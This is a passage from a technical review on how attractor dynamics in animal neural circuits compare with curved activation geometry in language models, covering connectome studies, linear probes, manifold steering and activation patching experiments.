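τ dhj/dt = −hj + (1/N) Σk [JI + JE cos(θj − θk)] rk + c,

where θj is the heading that neuron j prefers and rk is the firing rate of neuron k, which equals hk when hk is positive and zero otherwise. JI sets the strength of uniform inhibition, JE the strength of the part that depends on heading, and c is a constant input.

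Suppose there are six neurons, 60° apart, and only neurons 1 and 2 are active. Subtracting their equations removes JI and c, and leaves an equation for the difference d = h1 − h2:

τ dd/dt = −d + (JE/6)(1 − cos 60°)d = (JE/12 − 1)d.

The difference in activity between neurons 1 and 2 specifies where the bump lies between them. If JE is exactly 12, this difference never changes, so the bump can rest anywhere between the two neurons, which form a line attractor. When the bump reaches neuron 1, neuron 2 falls silent just as neuron 6 on the other side becomes active, and neurons 1 and 6 form the next line attractor. Six line attractors joined end to end make up the ring, which in state space is a closed loop of six straight segments rather than a smooth circle.

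If JE is 6, d shrinks at a rate of 0.5/τ. The bump then slides to the midpoint between two neurons, which leaves only six headings where it can rest. The six-neuron network also works at JE = 4, with three neurons active at a time, and at JE = 2.4, with four. In general, a network of N neurons works at N − 3 values of JE, so it needs at least four neurons.

The tuning has to be precise. Near JE = 12, an error of 1% makes the bump drift with a time constant of 100τ, and noise also moves it. The tolerance for both error and noise grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Noorman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the fly relies on such fine tuning. Their model has one ring of heading cells with ideal weights, while the fly has several cell types that contribute, synapses between heading cells in more than one structure, and neurons whose own properties might help sustain activity.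 The recordings also come from flies with fixed heads, so nobody knows how well the compass performs in a freely moving fly.

Simulations in *The head direction circuit of two insect species* gave a different result. In models of both the fly and the locust circuit, the bump settled into one of a few positions within three seconds of the input ending, although the positions were less distinct in the fly. Both studies' results could be consistent with the same anatomy, because the same pattern of connections can support either a continuous ring or a few resting points, depending on the value of JE. Synapse counts don't give that value.

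### Which side the fly supports

Theorists asked what a network would need in order to hold and update an angle, and the main predictions they derived were right for the fly. It would be odd for a mere summary of activity to predict rotation cells with shifted connections. The match between circuit, dynamics and behaviour is not perfect, although Langdon and colleagues describe it that way, because the fly's inhibition is redundant, its excitation is indirect and its synapse counts are uniform.

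Someone who thinks the explanation lies in the circuit can reply that the ring follows from the wiring, and that the wiring explains more. One could not infer from a ring of states that the bump needs P-EN2 cells in the dark but not in the light. The wiring also suggests what happens when two landmarks conflict. Hulse and colleagues found that the ring neurons most strongly tuned to polarised light have the strongest connections to the E-PGs and inhibit several other types of visual ring neuron, so the pattern of light in the sky may override other cues.

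Experiments on the fly can't distinguish between these readings, because each heading has its own small set of E-PG neurons. To put the bump at 90°, an experimenter has to excite the neurons for 90°, so the test proposed for the hypothalamus, which compares different groups of cells that produce the same position, is hardly possible here. The dispute is mostly about circuits where different sets of active cells can produce the same position.

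### Circuits without a visible ring

In most circuits, neighbouring neurons can have unrelated responses, so researchers need both the activity and the wiring of the same neurons. Wanner and Vishwanathan (2018), in *Methods for Mapping Neuronal Activity to Synaptic Connectivity*, describe how to get both in larval zebrafish, which are small and transparent. Researchers first record the neurons' activity with a light microscope, then reconstruct the wiring of the same tissue with an electron microscope.

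A circuit in the zebrafish hindbrain holds the eyes still between movements by adding up brief commands to move the eyes and retaining the total. Theorists have long explained this with a line attractor. Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) reconstructed this part of the brain and grouped its neurons by their connections alone. One group controlled the eyes and another the body. The eye group contained two loops, each made of three blocks of cells, which could supply the positive feedback that a line attractor needs. A model built from the synapses predicted how neurons would encode eye position, and its predictions matched recordings statistically, though not neuron by neuron. This result goes further than the fly's in one respect, because the researchers found the structure in the connections without a visible ring to guide them.

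Aaron Kuan and colleagues (2024) recorded neurons in the parietal cortex of a mouse while it chose between left and right in a virtual maze, then reconstructed the tissue. Excitatory neurons that were active before left choices preferentially contacted inhibitory neurons that also favoured left, and these preferentially contacted excitatory neurons that favoured right. The same pattern held with left and right swapped, so neurons favouring each choice suppressed those favouring the other. In the researchers' models, this arrangement amplifies a small difference between the two sides. This is consistent with activity moving towards one of two end points, but amplification alone doesn't create stable states. In the rank-one network, for example, activity dies out if the overlap is below 1, however much the connections slow its decay.

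The largest data set of this kind comes from the MICrONS project, which published its main results in 2025. It covers a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and combines recordings from about 75,000 neurons, made as the mouse watched videos, with a reconstruction of more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. Neurons that responded to similar visual features were more likely to connect than the distance between them would predict, both within and between visual areas. A ring attractor needs connections between similar cells, but so do circuits that only strengthen their input or remove noise from it. This finding about pairs of neurons therefore doesn't show that the connections confine the activity of the whole population to a manifold.

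Anatomy can also reveal a connection that a successful model leaves out. *Visuomotor decision-making through multifeature convergence in the larval zebrafish hindbrain* (2026) presents a simple model of how fish combine motion and brightness to decide where to swim. Adding mutual inhibition between the two cell groups that accumulate evidence about motion did not improve the model's fit to behaviour. But neurons in the fish send projections to the opposite side of the brain, and the motion cells become less active during motion in their non-preferred direction. Both findings indicate that the fish has mutual inhibition, perhaps for situations that the experiment did not include.

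### What a connectome leaves open

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not everything that determines how they behave. Hulse and colleagues could not see gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells, or the effects of neuropeptides, which are common in the fly's central complex. Synapse counts only roughly indicate synaptic strength, and a neuron's shape doesn't show how strongly it responds to input.

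This matters even in the rank-one network. Suppose a researcher knows all its connections, with every mi equal to 1 or −1 and ni = 2mi, but doesn't know the gain of each unit, the factor gi in its firing rate gi tanh(xi). The equation for position becomes

τ dκ/dt = −κ + 2g tanh κ,

where g is the average gain. If g is 1, the network can store a choice, as before. If g is 0.4, activity near zero fades with a time constant of 5τ and the network stores nothing. Both networks have the same connectome.

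Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem in general by training a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" that stood in for a real brain. The two had identical connections, but the student did not start with the teacher's gains and other single-neuron properties. Students could perform the teacher's task with quite different dynamics, so knowing the connections and the task was often not enough to recover the teacher's activity.

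Recordings from a small subset of neurons removed most of this ambiguity. The number required depends on the dimension of the network's activity, not on how many neurons it has. In the rank-one network, for example, a researcher who records one neuron and sees its activity fade with a time constant of 5τ can infer that the average gain is 0.4. Because the connectome specifies m, the researcher can then predict how the input to every other neuron will fade, without measuring any individual gain. If a network's activity has ten dimensions, researchers need to record roughly ten neurons or somewhat more, even if the network contains thousands.

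This result gives the manifold view limited support, since a few shared coordinates carry the information that the wiring diagram lacks. But the approach works only because the wiring is known. When Qian and colleagues fitted models to partial recordings without a connectome, the models contained false attractors. The approach also requires low-dimensional activity, so it would help much less with the responses of mouse visual cortex to thousands of images. Finally, the theory assumes that the student network has exactly the right connections, which no model of a real brain would have.

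Knowing what a circuit computes can sometimes replace recordings of its activity. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024) describes a model with the measured connections of 64 cell types in the fly's motion pathways. The researchers adjusted the unknown properties of neurons and synapses until the model could detect motion, and its cells then responded much as real ones had in earlier experiments. This is consistent with Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's finding that a connectome is often insufficient. The motion pathways have a structure that repeats across the visual field, which leaves fewer unknown values to adjust. A recurrent circuit that holds a memory may be much harder to predict.

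In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used anatomy to predict that six other cell types in the fly's visual system detect the orientation of edges. Nobody had recorded the predicted responses when the paper appeared, so the prediction is a fairer test than an explanation of known activity.

How much the exact wiring matters also depends on what researchers want to predict. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports that in a model of the fly larva's brain, the number and strength of each neuron's connections govern the overall response. Which neurons it connects to governs how inputs travel through the brain and which patterns of activity appear in the mushroom body, a centre for learning. A model that reproduces only the overall response could therefore connect many neurons to the wrong partners.

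## What observing curved geometry in language models establishes

Researchers can read every weight and record every activation in an open language model, which a connectome alone does not allow. Interpretability researchers still usually begin as neuroscientists do, by applying PCA to the activations for a set of related words and plotting the leading components. Many of these plots show curves.

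### Which concepts lie on curves

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in two small language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A circle needs at least two directions, so they grouped similar dictionary directions and examined the shape each group produced. They ranked 1,000 groups in GPT-2 by how hard it was to split the shape into simpler features, and the groups for weekdays, months and twentieth-century years were all in the top 30. The circles usually lay in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the group was active, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

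Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted the representations of colours and dates in an OpenAI model that turns a whole text into one vector. The colours formed a loop in colour-wheel order, and the dates formed one in calendar order. In GPT-2, the years from 1900 to 1999 formed an open curve, and their order along it almost exactly matched chronological order (rank correlation above 0.99). All three curves bend into a third dimension. So do the weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B, which look flat only because the usual plot shows two components. Like the twisted ring of head-direction cells, these curves occupy more dimensions than a plain loop or line needs.

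Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that the language model GPT-J's activations for numbers combine a line with several circles. The activations for 0 to 360 had patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and the first principal component rose roughly in a straight line from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted combination of a itself and the terms cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, and called this shape a generalised helix. The numbers 23 and 33, for example, share a position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and differ only along the line and on the circle with period 100.

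The helix probably leaves out some of the information GPT-J uses for arithmetic. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's activations with fitted values, the helix preserved addition better than nine principal components did, but it did worse than them on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) also reported curved geometry for ages and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B. In the same model, they found colours on a bowl-shaped surface, where hue runs around the bowl and lightness is the other coordinate. They describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and "partly hope", because nobody knows whether real activations satisfy the strict mathematical definition.

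### Seven points or a continuous circle

A plot of the average activation for each weekday contains only seven points, and the researcher draws the circle through them. Modell and colleagues show that if the values of a concept and their representations correspond one to one and continuously, the representations have the same topology as the concept. The representations of a continuous cyclic quantity would therefore form a loop, but those of seven separate weekdays would be seven separate points. Engels and colleagues had found a hint of a continuous loop in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

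Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, looked for text that would fill the gaps between weekdays on the circle, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a clock time moved a weekday's activation by at most 6.3° round the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Prompts expressing uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't fill the gaps either. They mostly moved the activation towards the centre along one day's spoke, rather than along the arc between the two days.

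Gupta and colleagues also collected nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday. The activations for each day were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding text shifted all seven days together. To remove this shift, they swapped the other six days into each excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations. Seven separate clusters remained, and the scatter within each fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius.

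The circle therefore gives the right order of the days, but positions between days don't seem to represent anything. Weekdays may be unusually likely to form clusters because there are only seven of them. Colours vary continuously, so they might be spread all the way around their loop.

### How text can produce circles and ripples

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive these shapes from how often words appear near one another. Their argument for the months has four steps:

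1. How often two months appear together, relative to how common each is, depends almost entirely on the gap between them. April and June should be about as strongly associated as September and November.
2. Simple word-embedding models, such as word2vec, learn one vector per word from such counts alone. The association between words i and j is roughly log(Pij / (Pi Pj)), where Pij is the probability that they appear near each other and Pi and Pj are their separate frequencies. The word vectors reproduce the leading eigenvectors of the table of associations, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.
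3. If the associations depend only on the gap round a cycle, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves, however the association varies with the gap.
4. If the association fades exponentially with the gap, the slowest waves are the largest. A sine and a cosine that each complete one cycle per year place the months on a circle, and the faster waves add ripples.

The case of the four seasons can be worked out by hand. Suppose each season has an association of 2 with itself, 1 with the seasons next to it and 0 with the opposite season. One eigenvector has the same value for all four seasons, so PCA removes it when it subtracts the mean. Two more have an eigenvalue of 2. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, they are proportional to (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), which are the cosine and sine of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. After scaling, the seasons lie at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0,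 −1), in order around a circle, although the table of associations contained no angles.

With many words on the cycle, the size of the wave that completes n cycles per year is proportional to

1 / √(1 + (πnσ)²),

where σ is the gap, in half-years, over which the association falls to 37%. If σ is 1, the second wave is about half as large as the first and the third about a third as large. A plot of two components therefore shows a circle, and a third component reveals a ripple. Years don't wrap round, so their waves don't fit a whole number of cycles and the curve stays open. The mathematics is the same as for the waves that PCA finds in slow random drift, except that here the similarity between neighbours is a real property of language.

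The predicted curves closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and activations in large language models. When Karkada and colleagues deleted every association between two months from the Wikipedia table, the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out "May", which is also a verb.) Other words had preserved the pattern. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and a handful of such seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months. The eigenvalues of the yearly waves grow in proportion to the number of words that vary with the season, whereas the deletion changes only 144 entries of the table.

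The proofs cover only word embeddings. The theory doesn't describe how a language model changes its vectors according to context, so the evidence that the theory applies to language models is the close match between its predictions and the measurements.

### Why an origin in the data leaves use undecided

A word-embedding model contains a circle of months but has no later layers that could use it to work out a date, so the shape can exist without any calculation on it. GPT-2 does have later layers, and Engels and colleagues asked it to add a number of days or months. It got 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions right, while guessing would give about 7 and 12. GPT-2 might use its circles for some other task, but having them did not enable it to do this one.

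A language model can still use geometry that originates in its training data. Training adapts the later layers to the vectors they receive from earlier ones, and a circle is convenient for cyclic addition. Karkada and colleagues believe that language models do use such geometry, but they cite other groups' experiments for this because their own theory concerns only where the shapes come from.

The ripples have two proposed explanations. Modell and colleagues suggest that bending is useful because each layer takes weighted sums of activations. If a concept's value z varies along a straight line, a weighted sum can recover only a scaled and shifted z. If the curve also bends in proportion to z², another weighted sum can recover z². Karkada and colleagues obtain ripples from word counts without assuming that the ripples are useful. Both explanations could be right, but since the second doesn't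 require ripples to be useful, finding them is weak evidence that a model benefits from them.

### Linear probes and four separate claims

Researchers usually look for a concept in a model with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict the concept. From the theory of word counts, we would already expect probes for dates and places to succeed. As with the linear decoder that Langdon and Engel fitted to their network, success doesn't show that the output depends on the information. The probe may also have found something other than the intended concept. In 23 × 17 = 391, the product of the units digits, 21, determines both the last digit of the answer, 1, and the carry, 2, so a probe for the last digit could succeed by reading the 21.

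Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested four claims on the same activations:

- The concept is decodable.
- Its values form a particular named shape.
- The concept owns the shape and doesn't inherit it from a related concept.
- The model's output depends on the directions that the shape occupies.

The study used GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, the models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark had found the helix. The models added and multiplied numbers from 0 to 99, and the analysis included only problems that the model answered correctly. The study recorded activations at five layers, always at the "=" sign just before the answer, and tested 108 concepts such as digits, carries and column sums. Each result is for one "cell", meaning one concept in one model, task and layer, with one of three ways of preprocessing the activations.

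A concept counted as decodable if the average activations for its values varied more than they did with the values shuffled. Without preprocessing, 89% of 1,620 cells met this criterion. But within each model and task, 78% to 91% of concept pairs shared directions more closely than expected by chance, so probes for different concepts often pick up the same activity.

Kumar and colleagues compared six candidate shapes against a smooth curve that doesn't repeat, using a Bayesian score that rewards a good fit and penalises unused flexibility. Among 1,457 cells, a ribbon scored highest in 1,208 and a torus in 230. The ribbon is a helix whose radius changes with the value. The torus combines circles with two periods. If these are 10 and 5, for example, the ten digits lie on a loop with a ripple, much like the months. They regard these results as a refinement of the helix. However, their candidate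 helix had one period instead of the generalised helix's four, so they did not show that a ribbon or torus fits better than the generalised helix.

### Owned and inherited shapes

For 46 of the concepts, Kumar and colleagues listed related concepts in advance. They removed the directions encoding those related concepts from the activations, then fitted the shape again. They classified a shape as owned by its concept if its advantage over the smooth curve increased, and as inherited otherwise. Of 1,330 shapes, 253 (19%) were owned. In one owned case, the sum of the two tens digits in GPT-J, the advantage nearly doubled after they removed the directions encoding both digits.

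The rule makes some results almost certain in advance. The last digit of a product depends only on the product of the units digits, so the average activations for each last digit are weighted averages of those for the units-digit products, and removing the directions for those products also removes the directions for the last digit. The last digit would therefore count as inherited even if later layers used it separately. A shape also counts as inherited if its advantage falls, even if it would still beat the alternatives. Conversely, a shape that appears to be owned could really come from a concept missing from the list. The 19% is therefore better evidence that probes find overlapping concepts than of how many shapes in a model belong to one concept alone.

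### How much the output depends on the shape

To test the last claim, Kumar and colleagues replaced the activation's component along chosen directions with its average over problems. They did this first for all the directions the probe had found (a median of nine), then for only those the shape occupied (at most five).

| Model and task | Owned | Inherited | Accuracy change, probe directions (points) | Accuracy change, shape directions (points) | Share of effect retained |
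|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, addition | 24 | 147 | −21.5 | −15.0 | 70% |
| GPT-J, multiplication | 50 | 199 | −11.2 | −7.6 | 68% |
| Llama, addition | 42 | 151 | −6.3 | −2.0 | 32% |
| Llama, multiplication | 46 | 226 | −4.0 | −2.2 | 55% |
| Pythia, addition | 42 | 149 | −15.5 | −6.7 | 43% |
| Pythia, multiplication | 49 | 205 | −20.0 | −13.8 | 69% |
| All | 253 | 1,077 | −12.6 | −7.7 | 61% |

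Removing the shape's directions thus had about 61% of the effect of removing all the probe's directions. Kumar and colleagues counted the output as dependent on a shape if this removal changed the correct answer's score by at least 0.5 more than removing the same number of random directions did. This was true of 41% of owned shapes and 42% of inherited ones, so the output was about equally likely to depend on either kind. The comparison with random directions is fairly lenient, because random directions contain very little of the activations' variance. Removing other directions with large variance might also have lowered accuracy.

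Only 46 of the 1,330 cells passed all four tests, partly because the standard for naming a shape was strict and just 419 cells met it. Some of the 46 repeat the same result under different preprocessing, and removing these repeats leaves 26.

These results all come from one token position, so they don't cover shapes that the model uses earlier, at the numbers. The linear method used to remove related concepts could also miss a concept that the model encodes in a curved way. No intervention moved the activation along the ribbon or torus. Replacing the activity in five directions with its average erases any curve there, but it also erases five signals that happen to form a curve when plotted, so a model that read each signal separately could lose just as much accuracy.

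## Interventions on curved activations in language models

Researchers can control the activity of a language model far more precisely than that of a brain. They can read every unit, set the activations at any layer to exact values, and run the remaining layers from there. They can also rerun the same input, changing only those values. In the hypothalamus experiments, exciting five neurons gave researchers only rough control over movement along the line attractor, and they could not return the mouse to exactly the same state for a second attempt.

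### Steering along a curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, used this control to compare curved and straight paths through the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model simple additions, such as asking which day comes four days after Monday, and similar questions about months, letters and ages. They worked with the residual stream at the last token in layer 28 of 32, by which point the model has largely settled on its answer. The experiment had five steps:

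1. They reduced the activations to 64 principal components, averaged them over all questions with the same answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. The curve was a closed loop for weekdays and months and an open one for letters and ages.
2. They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs, meaning the probability of each possible answer plus one figure for all other tokens. When the answer is Friday, most of the probability goes to Friday and much of the rest to Thursday and Saturday, so the outputs for weekdays also form a loop.
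3. They measured distances between points along each curve and checked whether the two sets of distances matched.
4. They steered the model from one answer to another through 50 stops, either along the activation curve or along a straight line, and recorded the output at each stop.
5. They reversed the test by choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it.

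At each of the 50 stops on a steering path, the Bhattacharyya distance, −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), measures how far the output p lies from the nearest point q on the output curve. The distance is zero when the two distributions are identical. The total over all the stops is called the path's energy, and a lower energy means more natural outputs. In the reverse test, R² measures how closely the path found by the search follows the activation curve.

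| Task | Correlation with output distances (curve / straight) | Energy (curve / straight) | R² in reverse test (search / straight line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday moved probability through Tuesday, then Wednesday. Steering along straight paths made probability jump between non-adjacent days, and sometimes made unrelated tokens more likely than any single answer.

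The absolute energies for weekdays are small. A total of 0.93 averages about 0.019 per stop, roughly the distance between an output that gives one day 100% probability and one that gives it 96%. The energies are probably small because the output on a straight path stays close to the first day for a while and then jumps to the last, so only a few stops in between are unusual.

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested a geometry that the model could not have learned in training. They assigned arbitrary nouns to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a sequence of 2,048 nouns from a random walk on the grid. The activations formed a curved sheet laid out like the grid, and steering along one direction of the sheet moved the model's predictions horizontally with little vertical change. This makes it less likely that the match between activations and outputs only reflects the statistics of ordinary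 text.

### What smooth outputs can show

Wurgaft and colleagues take these results as causal evidence that the geometry shapes behaviour. Moving the activation to a different place on the curve does change the answer predictably, which supports the claim about position. This is weaker evidence that the model uses the curvature, because a model without any circle of weekdays could produce much the same results.

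Suppose each weekday has its own direction, at right angles to the other six, and the average activation for a day points in that day's direction and has length 1. The score for each day is five times the activation's component along that day's direction. To turn the scores into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all seven.

| Activation | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
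|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for Monday | 96% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Halfway to Thursday in a straight line | 41% | 3% | 3% | 41% |
| Average for Tuesday | 0.6% | 96% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The averages for the seven days are all equally far apart, so their arrangement is not circular. A researcher can still draw a smooth curve through them in calendar order, and steering along it will produce Tuesday and then Wednesday because the curve passes through their averages. The straight path will skip both days. Distances along the activation curve and the output curve will also match almost perfectly, since both roughly count the days between two points. The correlations of 0.999 for letters and ages could have the same explanation, because distances along any two curves that pass through the ages in order, in steps of similar length, would be highly correlated.

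The correlation of 0.89 for straight-line distances between weekdays suggests that the circle in Llama is real. The example shows only that smooth steering does not depend on the circle.

The results could also depend on which activations the later layers received during training. Activations near the averages resemble those the model produces on ordinary questions, and training has adapted the later layers to them. A straight line through the middle of the loop may contain activations that the later layers never received. That difference would explain why outputs are good on the curve and bad off it, whatever shape the ordinary activations form. Jazayeri and Afraz raise a similar worry about unnatural activity in brains.

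The states between the averages may be less familiar to the model. Gupta and colleagues found that ordinary text produces almost no activations in the gaps between weekdays on the circle in the same model, although they looked at the weekday words rather than the answer position. If the gaps are empty at the answer position too, familiarity is a less plausible explanation for smooth outputs in those gaps.

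The two kinds of steering also differed in how much of the activation they replaced. To steer along the curve, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of each prompt's activation, but to steer along the straight line, they replaced the whole activation with a mixture of two averages, which removed everything specific to the prompt. This loss could explain some of the difference in energy. Running both paths within the same 64 components would have isolated the effect of curvature.

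The reverse test avoids some of these problems because the search was free to find activations away from the curve. But the search still had to produce Tuesday and Wednesday on the way to Thursday, so a path that passed near those days' averages would beat a straight line even if the days had separate directions. Wurgaft and colleagues also calculated R² only within the directions the curve occupies, so a path could leave the curve in other directions without lowering its score. In the test on ages, the search followed the curve only loosely even within these directions (R² of 0.47), so quite different activations can produce nearly the same outputs.

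They also ran the experiment on a small video model that predicts the next image of a car on a hill. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. However, they calculated the "output" probabilities for the car's position from the same activations, so this match is partly built in. The images the model produced are better evidence. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering in a straight line blurred it and then made it jump.

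### Results that would show that curvature matters

An informative experiment would leave some values out of the fit. If researchers fitted the curve without Wednesday and steered from Tuesday to Thursday, a model with a separate direction for each day would never produce Wednesday. If Llama did produce it, positions between the fitted points would have a meaning that did not come from the fit. Researchers could run the same test on ages by leaving out every second value.

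States on the curve might give better outputs only because they are more common in the model's ordinary activity. Researchers could test this by comparing states on and off the curve that are equally common. If those on the curve still gave better outputs, frequency could not be the reason.

Neither experiment would show that the model calculates with the curve. For that, researchers would have to change a value that the model still needs for a later step, as in experiments on a model's count of the characters in a line of text. Suppose Monday lies at 0° on the circle, so Tuesday and Sunday have the same cosine and opposite sines. If the model is asked to add two days to Tuesday, reversing only the sine should turn Tuesday into Sunday and change the answer from Thursday to Tuesday. This would show that the later calculation uses the sine as well as the cosine. The model could still be using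 a lookup table, and to rule that out, researchers would have to find the components that combine the two coordinates. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments changed outputs directly and did not test such intermediate values.

### Steering a model's beliefs about a distribution

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, tested steering on a quantity that varies continuously. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a long list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution, so the researchers treated these probabilities as the model's belief about the distribution's mean and spread. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations formed a smooth curve.

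They then steered last-layer activations from a mean of 300 towards 500. Moving halfway along the straight line to the average activation for 700 shifted the mean but also made the distribution much wider. Moving along the curve shifted the mean and kept the standard deviation close to 100. This test is more demanding than the weekday one because a successful intervention has to change the mean of the output without changing its standard deviation.

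The mathematics of normal distributions does not require a curve here. With a standard deviation of 100 and a mean of μ, the ideal score for a number n is −(n − μ)²/20,000, plus a constant. Averaging the scores for means of 300 and 700 gives

−(n − 500)²/20,000 − 2,

which is the score for a mean of 500 with the same standard deviation. If the model's scores had this form and were simple weighted sums of its activations, straight steering would have worked perfectly. The widening must therefore come from departures from this ideal, perhaps in how the model scores numbers far from the mean, or from the step that rescales the activations before scoring. After the last layer, only this rescaling and the scoring remain, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the curve in any longer calculation.

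The model also produces wide distributions without intervention. When Sarfati and colleagues changed the mean of the listed numbers from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its distribution widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. During this shift, the model's activations therefore left the curve that corresponds to a standard deviation of 100. The widening is reasonable, because a recent change in the numbers should make predictions less certain. Steering along the curve gives better control of the output, but it does not reproduce how the model updates its predictions.

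Another steering method used linear probes, one for each value of the mean. Moving activations along the difference between two of these probes again pushed the outputs away from the intended distributions. Moving them through a smooth sequence of probes kept the standard deviation steady only between means of about 300 and 500. The directions that best distinguish the means differ from those along which the activations lie, much as the readout direction in a neural circuit can differ from the directions of large variance.

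### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

Researchers often patch activations along a single direction, which they find by searching for one that changes the output as their hypothesis predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this search can find a direction that the model does not normally use.

Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output. The units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no connection to the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. The input therefore reaches the output only through unit 3.

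For an input of 1, the hidden state is (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5 it is (5, 0, 5). Suppose the first state is patched with the second along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2. The patch divides the difference in unit 1, which is 4, equally between the two units, giving (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced unit 3. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that this direction encodes the input.

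Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. They used the same kind of sentence as Sutter and colleagues, which the model must complete with whichever of two names has appeared only once. Earlier work had traced a signal about the position of the repeated name through attention heads and found that the MLP neurons in layer 8 contributed little. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction in those neurons anyway, and for another in the residual stream. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names, so 100% means the scores are equal.

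| What they patched in layer 8 | Reduction in score gap | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The layer has 3,072 MLP neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity don't affect the layer's output. A search therefore has many ignored directions that it could combine with a dormant one. Removing the ignored part eliminated most of the effect in the MLP neurons, but most of the effect in the residual stream remained.

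Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion because natural activations often vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful representation may include such a direction. They calculate that even unit 3, which actually carries the signal in the three-unit network, fails the test. The part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

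This calculation leaves the remainder shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as the original definition of patching requires, makes the output 5 again, so unit 3 passes. But the suspect direction then passes too, because its remainder lies along the same line. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this small network, whether or not the remainder is rescaled. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the axes of the hidden layer would exchange the directions' roles. The test is more useful in GPT-2, where the ignored part can be separated from established components.

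Wu and colleagues also consider switching 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything. The score gap can shrink by half without changing an answer, for instance when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that closes half the gap still matters. Both groups agree on the main finding about GPT-2, that the residual stream after layer 8 contains the name's position in usable form and the MLP neurons contain very little information about it.

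Manifold steering is less vulnerable to this problem than searching for a direction, because Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their curve to undisturbed activations in the residual stream. Fitting the curve this way also limits the freedom that the triviality objection relies on. Their reverse test is more vulnerable because it searched for any activations that gave the desired outputs, and the R² would not show whether those activations worked partly through a dormant direction outside the ones the curve occupies.

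### States the model never produces

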